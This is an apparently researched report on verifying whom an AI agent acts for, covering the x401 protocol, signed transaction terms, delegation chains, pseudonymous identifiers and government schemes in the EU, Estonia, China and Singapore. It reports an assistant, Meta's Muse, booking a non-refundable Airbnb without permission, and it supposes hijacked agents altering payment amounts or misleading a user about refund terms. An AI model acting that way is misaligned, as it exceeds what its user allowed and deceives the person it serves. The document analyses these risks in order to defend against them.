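A signed request can show an airline which company runs an assistant, but not which of that company's customers sent it. Biometric Update covered a November webinar at which Michael Zureik, an adviser to Indicio, gave the example of a traveller called Sarah. She gives her household AI assistant her frequent flyer login so that it can watch fares, and one night it redeems 120,000 of her miles. Her husband Tom may have asked it to find him a flight, or an intruder may have taken over the account, but the airline can't tell who made the request.

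The same company operates the assistant whether Sarah or Tom asks for the booking, but the principal is whoever asked. The difference matters to the airline because the miles belong to Sarah. The assistant may also have made the booking without being asked. Meta employees who tested Muse complained that it had booked a non-refundable Airbnb without permission, according to internal chats that Reuters obtained. Meta described the problems in the chats as isolated incidents.

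Several new schemes give the airline evidence about the person or company the agent acts for. In some, the person approves each action, while others let her sign a permission in advance.

### How a website asks for proof with x401

x401 is an open protocol that lets a website ask an agent for proof about the person behind it. Proof, a company that verifies identities and issues digital certificates, launched it in June 2026 and put it into production in October, according to an announcement carried by PYMNTS. The name refers to 401, the code a web server returns when a request lacks authorisation.

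The current specification is a draft by Buchner and Agarwal, in *x401*, who work for Proof and the payments company Circle. If the airline used it to protect its redemption page, the exchange would run like this:

1. The assistant asks the airline's server for the page.
2. The server replies with a `PROOF-REQUEST` header. It contains a request, signed by the airline, that lists the facts the airline wants and can name the issuers it accepts. It also includes a nonce and an expiry time.
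3. The assistant passes the request unchanged to Sarah's wallet, the software that holds her credentials. An assistant that can't call a wallet can give Sarah a link to a page that does.
4. The wallet checks that the request comes from the airline. If Sarah agrees, it returns the requested facts with a signature over the nonce.
5. The assistant asks for the page again, with the wallet's answer in a `PROOF-RESPONSE` header.
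6. The airline checks the signatures and the nonce, and decides whether it trusts the issuer.

The airline can then give the assistant a token so that the assistant doesn't have to repeat these steps on the next page. The token in the specification's example lasts five minutes.

The airline's signature in step 2 protects against a relay attack, in which a scammer asks for Sarah's redemption page, receives the airline's request and shows it to her on his own website. If she consented there, he could send her answer to the airline as his own. A signed request lists the web addresses where a wallet may answer it, so a wallet in her browser would refuse to answer on the scammer's site. The protocol also permits unsigned requests, which have no such list, and wallets on remote servers, which don't enforce the list. Buchner and Agarwal warn that a site is vulnerable to this attack if it checks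 only the nonce before accepting an answer to an unsigned request.

Proof issues its own credential after comparing a selfie with a government document, according to Biometric Update's *Proof, Superfluid test reusable identity for AI-agent wallet*. Websites can also accept credentials from other issuers. But the airline can learn from an identity credential only that Sarah took part in the exchange, not how many miles she agreed to spend.

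### Why a changed amount fails

The x401 specification doesn't define how a person signs the terms of a transaction. Proof's own service does that, using a feature of OpenID4VP, the standard that x401 uses to request credentials. According to Proof's *Sign Transactions*, the wallet shows the person the terms exactly as the website sent them, and her signature covers both her identity and the terms. In simplified form, the wallet computes

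s = Sign(k, nonce ‖ site ‖ time ‖ Hash(credential) ‖ terms)

where k is Sarah's private key and ‖ joins the parts as before. Proof's *Transaction Data Templates* lists formats for wire transfers, payment mandates and itemised purchases. It has none for air miles, though Proof offers to write new ones.

Take the sample wire transfer in those templates, $12,500 with the note "September retainer". Suppose Sarah wants to send it through her assistant, and a hijacker makes the assistant change the amount to $21,500. The result depends on when the change happens:

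| When the amount changes | What happens |
|---|---|
| After Sarah has signed | The text no longer matches the signature, so the bank rejects it |
| Between the bank and the wallet | If the bank signed its request, the wallet can detect the change. Otherwise Sarah sees $21,500 and may sign it, but the bank finds that the terms differ from those it sent |
| Before the bank writes its request | The bank asks her to approve $21,500. If she does, every check succeeds |

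Only Sarah can catch the last change, by reading the screen. The bank must also make the transfer described in the signed record and ignore any different amount the assistant sends later. *Types of Binding*, a guide from Germany's interior ministry (BMI), explains that signed transaction data lets a site detect when someone reuses a person's proof for a transaction that person never saw.

Proof says that people approve transactions on their own devices, but the private key is in Proof's cloud wallet, according to its *Credential Presentation (SD-JWT)*. The signature therefore shows that Proof's service used Sarah's key, and the bank relies on Proof to use it only after she approves. An intruder who controlled that service might be able to sign for her.

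The signature may not show who in Sarah's household gave the order, either. Proof can check a face when someone logs in again, but it doesn't necessarily do so for every transaction, according to Biometric Update. If Tom picked up Sarah's unlocked phone and the wallet didn't require a face check, he might be able to approve the redemption in her name.

### Proof's claims and the current specification

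Proof has promised more for x401 than the specification provides. Buchner (2026) wrote in *Introducing x401* that a website would know that a verified human had authorised the action, that the action fell within the approved scope and that nobody had revoked the permission. Proof's *x401*, a product page from the protocol's first version, says an agent "cannot exceed" the mandate a person has signed.

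The first version of *x401*, by Buchner and Louie, required the agent to put its own identifier into the request to the wallet, which tied the answer to that agent. Version 0.2.0 made this optional. The change helps assistants that can't call a wallet themselves, but a valid answer now shows the airline that Sarah responded to its request without showing which agent she meant to use. The specification also lists as an open question how a person could let an agent prove her identity without asking her each time. Proof's *Delegate Authority* describes a product for this, in which a person uses her credential to create a second one that names the agent and its permissions. The product is still in early access.

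Little evidence yet shows how many websites use x401. Proof says its service works with Muse, ChatGPT, Grok and Claude, but that compatibility is of little use until websites ask for proof. In September, the developer of Superfluid Wallet was still testing its x401 integration internally. Help Net Security's *Proof's x401 establishes an open protocol for AI agent identity and authorization* reports that Proof planned to submit the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that sets login standards.

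### Permission in advance

If Sarah wants her assistant to book a flight the moment a fare drops at three in the morning, asking her to approve the purchase defeats the point. She can instead sign a delegation credential, which says what the agent may do for her. The World Bank and the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, recommend recording seven things in every grant of authority, according to Biometric Update. Sarah's might look like this:

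| Item | Sarah's credential |
|---|---|
| Principal | Sarah |
| Grantor, who signs the permission | Sarah; for a company, it might be a director |
| Agent | The identifier of her household assistant |
| Permitted acts and limits | Redeem up to 60,000 miles for flights |
| Validity period | 1 to 31 December 2026 |
| Status | Active, unless she revokes it |
| Further delegation | Allowed |

MCP-I, a framework that adds identity to the Model Context Protocol, records permission in credentials. Biometric Update's *Vouched donates MCP-I framework to Decentralized Identity Foundation* explains that MCP-I uses decentralized identifiers (DIDs) and verifiable credentials, which let a service check the whole chain from a person to an agent's action, even if it has never dealt with the person or the agent. Vouched, which developed MCP-I, compares the credential to a notarised power of attorney, with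 the agent as the attorney.

With such a credential, the airline would have refused the assistant's request to redeem 120,000 miles, whoever gave the order. But it would accept an order to redeem 50,000 miles from Sarah, Tom or a hijacker if it came through her assistant. A delegation credential limits the harm an order can do, but doesn't show who gave it. To find out who did, the airline still needs a fresh approval from Sarah, which it could reasonably require only above a certain number of miles.

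AAuth, another set of Internet-Drafts, names the user and the agent separately. IETF's *AAuth-Bootstrap* (2026) defines a "person" as the user or organisation an agent acts for, and gives the agent its own name, such as `aauth:assistant@operator.example`. The agent proves with every request that it holds its key, according to IETF's *AAuth-Protocol* (2026).

Buchner, by contrast, argues that agents should have no independent identity and should inherit that of the human who authorised them, because a human can be held accountable. Accountability does require naming the human, but naming the agent as well lets the airline suspend a faulty assistant without suspending Sarah. If Sarah misuses the assistant, the airline can also refuse her requests and keep serving its other users.

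When the principal is a company, a verifier has more to check. An earlier announcement by Proof and the business-data company Enigma distinguished between the company's identity, the identity of the individual acting for it, and that individual's authority to take the action in question. For example, an airline employee may have no authority to sign for the airline. Biometric Update adds that evidence of a company's existence doesn't confirm that a particular bank account can receive its funds.

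For the woman with the Friday flight, the airline is the principal and its call-centre contractor is the operator. The airline could sign a credential that authorises the contractor's agent to collect passport numbers for entry checks. Her phone would then have evidence that the airline had authorised the agent, which a card published by the contractor can't provide.

### Chains of agents

An agent with permission to book a trip may hand part of the job to another company's agent. IETF's *Agent Delegation Profile* (2026), a September draft by individual contributors, describes a rental service that receives a request from an agent two steps removed from the customer and run by a company the customer has never dealt with. The rental service needs proof that the authority came from the customer and that no agent along the way gave itself more authority than it received. It must be able to check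 both without contacting anyone in the chain.

The usual solution is for every step to pass on the same permission or a smaller one, which the Decentralized Identity Foundation calls attenuation. If P₀ is what Sarah allows, and P₁ and P₂ are what the next two agents receive, then

P₂ ⊆ P₁ ⊆ P₀

Suppose Sarah's assistant may redeem 60,000 miles in December. It signs a credential that lets a flight-booking agent redeem 40,000 miles this week. The booking agent presents both credentials to the airline, which checks that:

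1. Sarah signed the first credential, and it names the assistant.
2. The assistant signed the second with the key of the agent named in the first, and it names the booking agent.
3. The second credential permits nothing that the first does not.
4. The booking agent can sign a nonce with its own key.

If the booking agent changed its limit to 80,000, the assistant's signature would no longer match. If the assistant itself had granted 80,000, the third check would fail.

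These checks don't stop two agents from overspending together. The assistant could authorize the booking agent and a second agent that works with a hotel chain to spend 40,000 miles each. Each credential is within Sarah's limit of 60,000, but the agents could spend 80,000 between them. The airline and the hotel would have to share a running total to notice. A site that checks credentials without contacting anyone also can't learn that Sarah cancelled the permission an hour ago. A short validity period limits how long a cancelled permission stays usable.

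Companies have not agreed on a way to verify such chains across organisations. The IETF has not endorsed the September draft, and Vouched describes MCP-I as a starting point for further work. Buchner and Agarwal name several formats that could carry evidence of delegation but do not choose one. The World Bank found that national ID systems are good at authenticating the person who approves an action. Methods for establishing whom an agent acts for, and whether the action is within its authority, still need work. Until companies agree on a format, the airline may be unable to read a credential that the hotel accepts.

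Sarah's permission also passes through the operator, the company that runs the assistant, which turns it into instructions for the model. IETF's *Agent Delegation Receipts* (2026) points out that whether the agent does what the user intended depends on the honesty and competence of each party in between. Under this proposal, Sarah would sign a receipt that includes a hash of the operator's instructions, and the receipt would go into a public log before the agent acts. If the operator later replaced "find the cheapest flight" with "prefer our partner airlines", the new instructions wouldn't match the hash, and an investigator could prove the change. Sarah would still have to understand the original instructions to know whether they served her.

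### What the person knew when she approved

A valid signature on a transaction shows that someone with access to Sarah's wallet approved the terms, but not that the assistant described them fairly. In the Airbnb case, Muse couldn't have booked the room without any approval if it had needed a signature. But Proof's format for itemised purchases requires only a currency and, for each item, a quantity, a price and a label. Unless the site writes "non-refundable" into the label or description, the wallet doesn't show it. The assistant could tell Sarah in the chat that she can cancel a non-refundable booking at any time, and her signature on the price would still be valid.

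Approvals of a general goal leave even more to the agent. In Proof's demonstration *Agent Authorization*, the user authorises the instruction "Find me a 4-season backpacking tent from Summit Co under $500". The record has separate fields for the seller and the $500, so software can enforce both. But "4-season" appears only in the summary, so a summer tent from Summit Co for $480 would pass an automatic check of those fields. Another of Proof's samples authorises a charge of $19.99 a month, but "monthly" appears only in the summary because the format has no field for how often the seller may charge.

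AP2, Google's protocol for payments by agents, separates two kinds of approval. An open mandate records the user's goals and limits before the agent has chosen anything, and a closed mandate authorises a particular checkout. According to AP2's *Payment Mandate*, the shopping agent writes the content of the payment mandate, and a "trusted surface" shows it to the user. This prevents the agent from displaying one price and submitting another, but the agent still chooses which product to show the user.

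The signature doesn't cover the rest of the task either. Sarah might ask her assistant to move her flight and cancel her hotel, then approve the new flight. The airline would have a valid record even if the assistant never cancelled the hotel, ignored a cheaper flight, or sent her travel plans to an advertiser.

Such records do more to protect the seller than the buyer. The company Proof promotes its service as a way to capture consent that a customer can't later deny. That is fair if Sarah regrets a purchase she understood. But if her assistant misled her, the airline can produce her signature, and she has to prove what the assistant told her. Wallets could help by keeping the assistant's description of the purchase with the signed terms.

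### How a stable identifier lets sites track people

A credential that proves whom an agent acts for can also make that person easier to track across the web. According to Biometric Update, Indicio warns that sites can track where Sarah and Tom travel if an agent shows the same key everywhere. The airline, a hotel and a pharmacy could each record the key, and anyone who combined their records could learn much about the family's life. This would work even if none of the three knew Sarah's name, and any one that did could share it with the others.

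**Selective disclosure** reduces what each site learns. The format that Proof uses, SD-JWT, works in three steps:

1. For each fact, the issuer picks a random value, the salt, and computes d = Hash(salt, name of the fact, value).
2. The issuer signs the list of these digests together with Sarah's public key.
3. To reveal that she is over 18, the wallet sends the salt and value for that fact alone. The site recomputes d and looks for it in the signed list.

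Without the salt, a site could compute the digests for "over 18: true" and "over 18: false" and see which one was on the list.

Proof's service can give a site more personal information than it needs. According to Proof's *Verify a Credential (OID4VP)*, the service offers two sets of facts. One gives a person's first name, surname and whether they are over 18. The other gives their age status and US nationality without their name. A site can request signed terms only with the first set, so a wine shop that wants a customer's signature on an order and proof that they are an adult also receives their full name. A site can also ask the customer to sign a record of their IP address and a device identifier, which are useful for both preventing fraud and tracking.

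Proof and Circle say a merchant can check a credential without contacting Proof, according to Investing News Network's *Proof and Circle Show How AI Agents Can Prove Who They Act*. But Proof's cloud wallet shows Sarah who is asking and then assembles each answer, so Proof could see which sites her agents deal with and what she signs.

Hiding facts also doesn't stop sites from matching records. Each time Sarah presents the same credential, the signed list and her public key are unchanged, so two sites that learned only that she is over 18 could tell they had served the same person. To prevent this, the issuer can give her many copies of the credential, each with new salts and a new key, and the wallet can use a different copy at each site. Buchner and Agarwal mention the risk of correlation and advise developers to consider proofs specific to each site, but don't require such proofs.

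Agent cards have a similar problem, since an ordinary A2A card shows everything to everyone. *SD Agent* (Nandakumar and Jennings, 2026) proposes the SD-Card, an agent card in SD-JWT format. An agent could reveal its skills to one client and its contact details to another, and both could check the publisher's signature. Sarah's assistant could show a hotel that it handles bookings without listing the medical services it also uses. A scammer could use the format to hide anything that might look suspicious, so a client would have to decide which facts to require. The March draft has expired, and *agent-sd-card* has replaced it.

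### Pairwise identifiers and who can unmask the user

A site often needs to recognise a returning agent without knowing whose it is. Hadfield and colleagues propose pairwise pseudonymous identifiers, which a workshop of 25 specialists designed in August 2026. "Pairwise" means that an agent has a different identifier for each party it deals with. A registry could compute them as

ID = Hash(secret, Sarah's record, site)

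so that the airline always sees `p7f3` and the hotel always sees `k92a`. Each can keep a history of the agent's visits, but they can't match the two identifiers without the registry's secret.

When an agent registers, the registry links it to a responsible person or company. A site can then ignore the agent's identity, confirm only that its identifier exists, or ask the registry for details such as the agent's permissions or its principal. Confirming the identifier may be enough for a small purchase, while a bank might demand the principal's name before a large transfer. A neutral third party could hold sensitive records in escrow and release them only through due legal process after an agent had caused harm.

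Sarah's name would therefore remain hidden from some parties but not from others:

| Who | When they could identify Sarah |
|---|---|
| The assistant's operator | At any time, if her account is in her name |
| The registry | At any time, unless it hands the link to an escrow service and keeps no copy |
| The escrow service | At any time in technical terms; the rules would forbid it to look without legal process |
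| A website | When her agent permits a query about its principal, or when she gives her name |
| Several websites together | When they all have her email address, card number or IP address |
| Police or a court | When they can compel the registry or escrow service to answer |

Someone who broke into the registry's computers could identify everyone at once, so it would be worth splitting the records between two organisations. The registry would also learn about Sarah's habits if sites contacted it at every visit. Signed credentials that sites can check themselves would avoid that, but revoking them would take longer.

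IETF's *AAuth-Headers* (2026) lets a site require either just a signed request proving that the agent holds a key, or the agent's verified identity. A key with no registry entry is a lighter form of pseudonym that gives Sarah more privacy, but the police would have no registry to check if her agent attacked the site.

A pseudonym can protect Sarah while she is only looking at fares, but not for the whole trip, because an airline needs a passenger's real name before she boards. Her assistant could watch fares for months as `p7f3` and reveal her name when she buys a ticket. The airline could then link those months of searches to her name, because the identifier had stayed the same. Her assistant could avoid this by using a new identifier on every visit, but then the airline couldn't recognise an agent it had banned the day before.

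## Government identity schemes and disclosure laws for agents

Operators can ignore most of the identity schemes described so far, and one that doesn't want anyone to trace its agents probably will. A government can take that choice away. It could impose any of three duties on the agent that asked the woman for her passport number, or on the company behind it:

- to tell her that it is an AI
- to tell her which AI it is and who runs it
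- to enter the agent in an official register before it contacts anyone

A law can require agents to disclose that they are AI, require them to name their operators, or set up a register, without doing all three. An agent can say "I am an AI assistant" without naming its operator. A register that only the police can search doesn't help a member of the public find out who operates an agent. A law could also make agents name their operators in every message without setting up a register.

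### Article 50 of the EU AI Act

If an AI agent deals directly with people, Article 50(1) of the EU AI Act requires its provider to design it so that those people learn they are dealing with an AI, unless this would be obvious to a reasonably observant person. The provider is the company that develops the agent, or has it developed, and offers or uses it under its own name.

Article 50 of the EU AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026, according to Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026), and the Digital Omnibus, a law amending the Act, deferred only certain parts of it. Generative AI systems already on the market were given until 2 December to start putting machine-readable marks in their output, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The EU AI Act’s Transparency Rules* (2026), which adds that open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard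 says that people must get the required information by their first interaction with the system, and that a company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum fines are lower for small companies.

Article 50(1) doesn't require the agent to say which AI it is or who runs it. Chan and colleagues noted this gap when they proposed IDs in 2024. Someone who knows she is dealing with an AI may still not know that this particular system is easy to hijack, or whom to pursue if it harms her.

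The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains that a company remains the "deployer" of a system even if contractors help to operate it on the company's behalf and under its control. The airline may therefore be the deployer of its call-centre contractor's agent. But Article 50's duties for deployers cover only emotion recognition, biometric categorisation, deepfakes and some published text. The agent could comply with Article 50(1) by opening with "You are chatting with an AI", without naming the airline or the contractor. EU data protection law separately requires a company that collects personal data from someone to tell them who it is. An honest airline would therefore have to name itself before taking the passport number, but a scammer would name the airline too.

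Article 50(1) requires disclosure only to people, so the woman's assistant doesn't have to identify itself as an AI when it deals with the airline's web server. *AI agents cannot be governed without their own digital identity* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CEPS, argues that the EU should start building a digital identity infrastructure for agents, because the present one is designed only for humans and legally constituted organisations.

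### Estonia, China and Singapore

Three countries have gone beyond disclosure, though none has yet made every agent register:

| Scheme | Who issues the identity | What it records | Is it binding? | Progress by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estonia's AI ID codes | The state | Whom an agent acts for and what it may do | Not yet | A decision to develop the codes |
| China's agent identity codes | Registration service providers | A unique code, with an account and credentials | No, but the government plans a mandatory version | More than 2,000 codes issued |
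| China's distributed digital identity | A state-authorised blockchain, after official checks | Identifiers, keys and credentials of people, organisations and equipment | Registration is voluntary | Rules published, in force from March 2027 |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Each organisation, for its own agents | The agent's identity and permissions | No | Guidance published |

**Estonia.** In June 2026, Prime Minister Kristen Michal backed an advisory board's proposal for "AI ID codes", according to the Government of Estonia's *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026). An agent with a code could act for a person or organisation within defined limits, and others could verify and audit what it did. According to ERR News' *Estonia to become first country to issue ID codes to AI agents*, an agent might, for example, be allowed only to view data,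 prepare a document, draw up a payment, or act within a monetary limit. The code would serve much the same purpose as the delegation credential that Sarah signs for her household assistant.

Euronews' *Estonia creates AI ID codes to govern autonomous agents* (2026) reports that the government also wants to keep people from having to give an assistant access to all their rights, services and data. This is a real risk in Estonia, where people use one electronic identity for many public services. An assistant given that identity to renew a permit could also use it for many other things.

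The codes are still only planned, and CPO Magazine's *Estonia Plans Digital IDs for AI Agents for Accountability Purposes* described the plan as incomplete. RIA's *Reason Reserve / Aruait* describes a related state project that would, in the future, let people authorise their agents to apply for permits and submit documents.

**China's identity codes.** Estonia wanted to be the first country to give agents digital identities, but China was quicker to issue them. Lin and Zhang (2026), in *China unveils first national standard system for AI agent interconnection*, report that agents serving key industries received more than 2,000 identity codes at a conference in Beijing in July. The codes belong to a series of seven standards, GB/Z 185-2026, which more than 70 companies helped to write. The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026) describes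 how the identity system works:

1. A registration service provider verifies an agent.
2. The provider opens an account for the agent, assigns it a code that no other agent has, and issues its credentials.
3. Before two agents interact, each authenticates the other. They use the result to decide what the other may do.
4. The provider can later update, suspend, reactivate or revoke the identity.

Mutual authentication is stricter than the A2A protocol, which doesn't require an agent that makes the first contact to show a card. The ministry's explanation omits two details that determine how useful a code is: what the provider has to check before it approves an agent, and whether 10,000 simultaneous sessions of the airline's agent would count as one agent or 10,000.

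The standards are labelled "GB/Z", which marks guidance documents, so they don't bind anyone yet. Such documents used to get little attention for that reason, according to *Summary of China's SAC/TC28 Standards Week of 2026* by SESEC, which follows Chinese standards for European industry. But China's standards agency plans to make the identity-code standards mandatory after a trial with pilot organisations, according to SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization*. SESEC warns that every agent operating in China may soon need a code.

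Identity codes may come to phones first. On 6 November the ministry issued a notice on phones, tablets and wearables with preinstalled agents. These agents should have a unique identity code based on the new standards, according to ITHome's *工信部加强智能体终端设备进网管理，规范终端与智能体适配*. The requirement is part of the rules for network access testing, which the devices must go through, so manufacturers have more reason to comply than they would with a standard alone.

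The same notice covers changes that an operator makes to an agent, which most identity records don't capture. A manufacturer that wants to upgrade the agents on phones already in use must send the ministry a plan and then a report, and experts review the upgrade before the manufacturer can formally offer it to users. Yesky's *工信部为智能体终端立规* adds that a state research academy and testing bodies will build a database of agent versions and the devices they suit. An outside body would then know about upgrades sent to phones, but it is less clear that anyone would notice if the manufacturer replaced a model running on its own servers.

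The notice also favours companies that want to keep agents out. App stores are to have developers sign an electronic declaration of whether agents may use their apps, and an agent may not force its way into an app whose developer hasn't agreed. Under such a rule, Meta's Muse would have needed Amazon's consent to shop in Amazon's app, however well it identified itself.

**China's distributed digital identity.** A second Chinese scheme covers people and organisations, but it has no separate category for agents and covers them only indirectly. Biometric Update's *China moving to distributed digital ID on blockchain as of March 2027* reports that eleven government bodies issued the rules, which encourage using the system for AI agent identity. The rules are set out in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于印发《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》的通知* (2026). The police ministry verifies individuals within China,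 the authority that manages company codes verifies businesses, and the industry ministry verifies industrial equipment and objects.

An agent's identity would probably have to depend on a person's or company's. The rules offer a way to connect the two, because users can sign their own credentials to release data or let someone handle business for them. The airline could use such a credential to authorise its contractor, though the rules don't say whether the recipient may be an AI agent.

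The identifiers resemble the DIDs described earlier, but the system is much more centralised than the word "distributed" suggests. An operator authorised by the Cyberspace Administration runs the blockchain and keeps the directory of identifiers. All participating organisations must use the public service that the Administration authorises.

**Singapore.** The Infocomm Media Development Authority published a framework for AI agents in January 2026. The framework is voluntary, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*, and applies both to organisations that build their own agents and to those that use someone else's. It recommends, among other measures, limiting each agent's access to tools and defining "a robust identity and permissions framework", in the words of the law firm Rajah & Tann. An airline that did this could tell which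 of its agents had opened a passport database and whether that agent was allowed to. This wouldn't help a passenger recognise a spoofed identity unless the airline also gave her phone something to check. The government calls the framework a living document and is preparing guidelines for testing agents, according to MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*.

### Consultation in the United States

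In February 2026, NIST published a non-binding concept paper on agent identity to invite comments. It received roughly 650 responses and has since published a summary of them. In September, banking regulators and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the part of the US Treasury that works against money laundering, issued a joint statement on verifiable credentials. These credentials can help a bank establish who a customer is, but the bank would need separate evidence that the customer had authorised an agent's payment.

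### Scam calls and the case for selective requirements

Chan and colleagues oppose a universal ID requirement because IDs have their own costs and risks. They would introduce IDs first for agents that talk to people or make large payments. An agent that talks to people can persuade them to do things it couldn't do itself. With IDs, banks could turn away agents that seem likely to make mistakes and could investigate when something goes wrong.

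In Chan and colleagues' scam-call scenario, the police start from the IDs in a telephone company's call records and follow the links to the scammer, perhaps with a warrant for the AI companies' logs. This works only if the scammer's agents present IDs, so Chan and colleagues suggest that the telephone company could refuse to connect agents without them. However, they generally recommend that agents without IDs still have access to services, perhaps at a slower rate.

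A rate limit could satisfy both aims. If an agent without an ID were limited to ten calls a day, a home assistant could still call restaurants, but a scammer phoning 5,000 airline passengers in a day would need 500 accounts. The limit's effectiveness would then depend on how well the telephone company checks people who open accounts.

The telephone company also has to know which callers are agents. Chan and colleagues suggest tests like CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to tell people from software. A caller that failed would have to present an ID or accept restrictions. But they expect AI systems to get better at passing such tests, and a scammer would choose a system that could pass. The telephone company would then have to either believe callers who said they were human or ask every caller for identification.

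Payments are an easier place to start because governments already require banks to check identities for certain transactions, whether a person or a program sends the order. A bank can therefore ask about the agent without first having to detect it.

### The surveillance objection

If an agent must identify itself wherever it goes, its ID can leave a record of what its user does. Chan and colleagues compare this to cookies, the small files that let companies follow people across websites. Even if an ID doesn't contain a name, the times and details of the agent's activities may be enough to identify the user. If an AI company keeps a list matching IDs to accounts, a hacker can steal the list, or a government can force the company to hand over the names.

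China's plans make the objection more concrete. If the identity codes become mandatory and agents have to authenticate each other before every interaction, the same traceable code could appear in the records of every service an assistant uses. Chinese descriptions of the plans present traceability as a way to build trust, and the first codes went to agents serving key industries. The descriptions don't show that officials use the codes to follow individuals, but tracing every harmful agent requires a system that can trace all agents.

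Supporters of IDs can reply that a register doesn't have to show everyone the same identifier. The pairwise pseudonyms and escrow services described earlier would keep websites from combining their records, and would let the police learn a name only through legal process. This protects people well against companies, but less well against a government that can change the rules for opening the escrow.

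Limiting where agents need IDs is a stronger safeguard, because data can't leak if nobody collects it. A bank already knows its customers and would learn little more about them from an agent ID on a large transfer, but requiring an ID for every web search would create a new record of what people read. The limit would be hard to maintain. Chan and colleagues expect pressure to attach more information to IDs once they exist, since a service that suffers abuse will want any data that might predict it. They also worry that services could use this information to rank users and unfairly refuse some of them.

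### Agents without a company behind them

Someone who runs an agent on her own computer has no AI company to issue its ID. If many services required an ID, she would have to give up those services or move to a commercial provider, which could then see what her agent does. Even without a legal requirement, users may prefer their agents to deal only with agents that have IDs, and people whose agents lack them would be at a growing disadvantage.

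Chan and colleagues suggest a service modelled on Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues website certificates automatically. It would remove most of the cost and trouble for people who run their own agents, but scammers could use it just as easily. Requiring proof of identity to keep scammers out would bring back the privacy problem for everyone else. For a small purchase, an automatically issued ID might be enough, since the shop mainly needs to recognise an agent that has misbehaved before. An agent could reasonably have to show more proof of identity before phoning thousands of strangers.

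### Evasion by wrongdoers

Critics can also argue that IDs would burden honest people and miss criminals. A scammer who can't avoid IDs can borrow one, or have someone with a good ID buy something and pass it on. Chan and colleagues compare the second method to an adult buying alcohol for a minor, and see no easy way to stop it. They suggest that people may hesitate to lend an ID because the borrower could ruin its reputation, but this won't deter a lender who can easily get another ID.

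The best reply is that many harmful agents will belong to people who aren't trying to hide. In another of the paper's scenarios, a user's shopping agent malfunctions and floods forums and other services with messages. A forum can block the agent's account or internet address, but the agent can carry on elsewhere. If the agent has an ID, which this user has no reason to avoid, several services can report it to the company running it, which can shut it down and tell the user. There is much less evidence that IDs would reduce deliberate fraud.

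### Registration and liability

None of these schemes makes an operator liable for an agent's actions merely because the operator registered it. The EU can fine a provider whose system doesn't disclose that it is an AI, but the fine doesn't compensate a passenger whose passport number the system leaked. According to Estonia's announcement, it must be clear who is "ultimately responsible", but the announcement doesn't yet specify what that party would owe. China's identity codes are guidance for now. But its new digital identity rules set out responsibilities for the blockchain's operator, credential issuers and users, and stress compliance with cybersecurity and personal data laws, according to CCTV's *国家网信办等十一部门联合公布《分布式数字身份互通互认应用规定》* (2026).

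Singapore's framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law points out that organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. An airline there would still be responsible for its agent even if it left the agent out of a register.

A register could still make a claim much easier to bring, because the woman would know which company to write to. An entry could name the contractor that runs the agent, the airline it acts for, or both, so she might have to choose between them.

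A government could make the registered operator pay for any harm done under its agent's ID. Victims would no longer have to prove who was at fault, and operators would guard their keys more carefully. But if a thief copied an operator's key, the operator would have to pay for the thief's fraud, and careful operators might avoid registering if the law let them. Chan and colleagues advise investigators not to treat an ID as conclusive evidence. A fairer rule might presume that the registered operator was responsible unless it could show that someone else had used the key, though a household with no server logs would find that hard to show.

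## Whether people use identity labels: the case of website certificates

Software reads most of the records described so far, but the woman with the Friday flight sees only a text message and, at best, a short label such as "Verified: Example Airlines". Browsers showed a very similar label for more than a decade, starting with Internet Explorer 7. For some websites, they displayed the legal name of the company behind the site next to the web address. They took the name from an extended validation (EV) certificate, which a certification authority issues after checking the company as well as its control of the domain.

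### What an EV certificate certifies

Certification authorities and browser makers agree the rules for these certificates in an industry body. Under the current edition, CA/Browser Forum's *EV Guidelines 2.0.4*, the authority must check that:

- the company legally exists under this exact name, according to the government agency that registered it
- it has a real place of business, not just a PO box
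- it is able to do business, which it can show with three years of existence or a bank account, for example
- it controls the domain
- it answers at a phone number or address that independent records link to it
- the people who requested the certificate had the authority to do so

The certificate gives the company's name, address, jurisdiction and registration number, but most browsers displayed only the name and a country code. Even an accurate name could be confusing. For example, the budgeting site mint.com appeared as "Intuit Inc."

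According to the CA/Browser Forum, an EV certificate covers only a company's identity and gives no assurance that the company is honest, obeys the law or is safe to deal with. A fraudster with a properly registered company can qualify for one.

### The second "Stripe, Inc"

Stripe, the payments company, is a Delaware corporation. In December 2017 the security researcher Ian Carroll showed that he could get an EV certificate in the same name by registering another "Stripe, Inc" in Kentucky. Bramus (2018), in *Extended Validation Is Broken*, quotes Carroll as saying that the company cost $100, the certificate cost $77 and the work took less than an hour of his time. Comodo, the certificate authority, issued the certificate about 48 hours after he incorporated the company.

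Carroll's company existed, its name was "Stripe, Inc" and he was entitled to act for it. Nobody had forged anything or skipped a check. The demonstration was most striking in Safari, which at the time showed the company name instead of the web address. Willison points out in *Extended Validation is Broken* that an attacker wouldn't have needed a convincing domain name.

Comodo revoked the certificate in March 2018, then decided that it shouldn't have. Comodo CA (2018) explained that an employee had revoked it because Carroll formed the company for its potential to confuse people. But his site held only an essay on the weakness of EV, and senior managers found no attempt to deceive anyone. They apologised and offered him a new certificate. In future, staff would look for deceptive, criminal or harmful use of a name shared with another company. Comodo would therefore have to judge how certificate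 holders behaved, probably only after someone had complained.

Other authorities had the same problem. In April 2018, Hardeman (2018) protested on a Mozilla mailing list that a second authority had certified the Kentucky company, and another participant replied that the certificate fully complied with the rules. DigiCert (2018) conceded that researchers could legitimately obtain such certificates, but said it compares each request with EV certificates it has already issued. If another customer holds one for the same name, DigiCert asks that customer to confirm the request. This helps a well-known company that applied first, but if the impostor applied first, the well-known company would have to justify its own request.

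### What users did when Chrome hid the label

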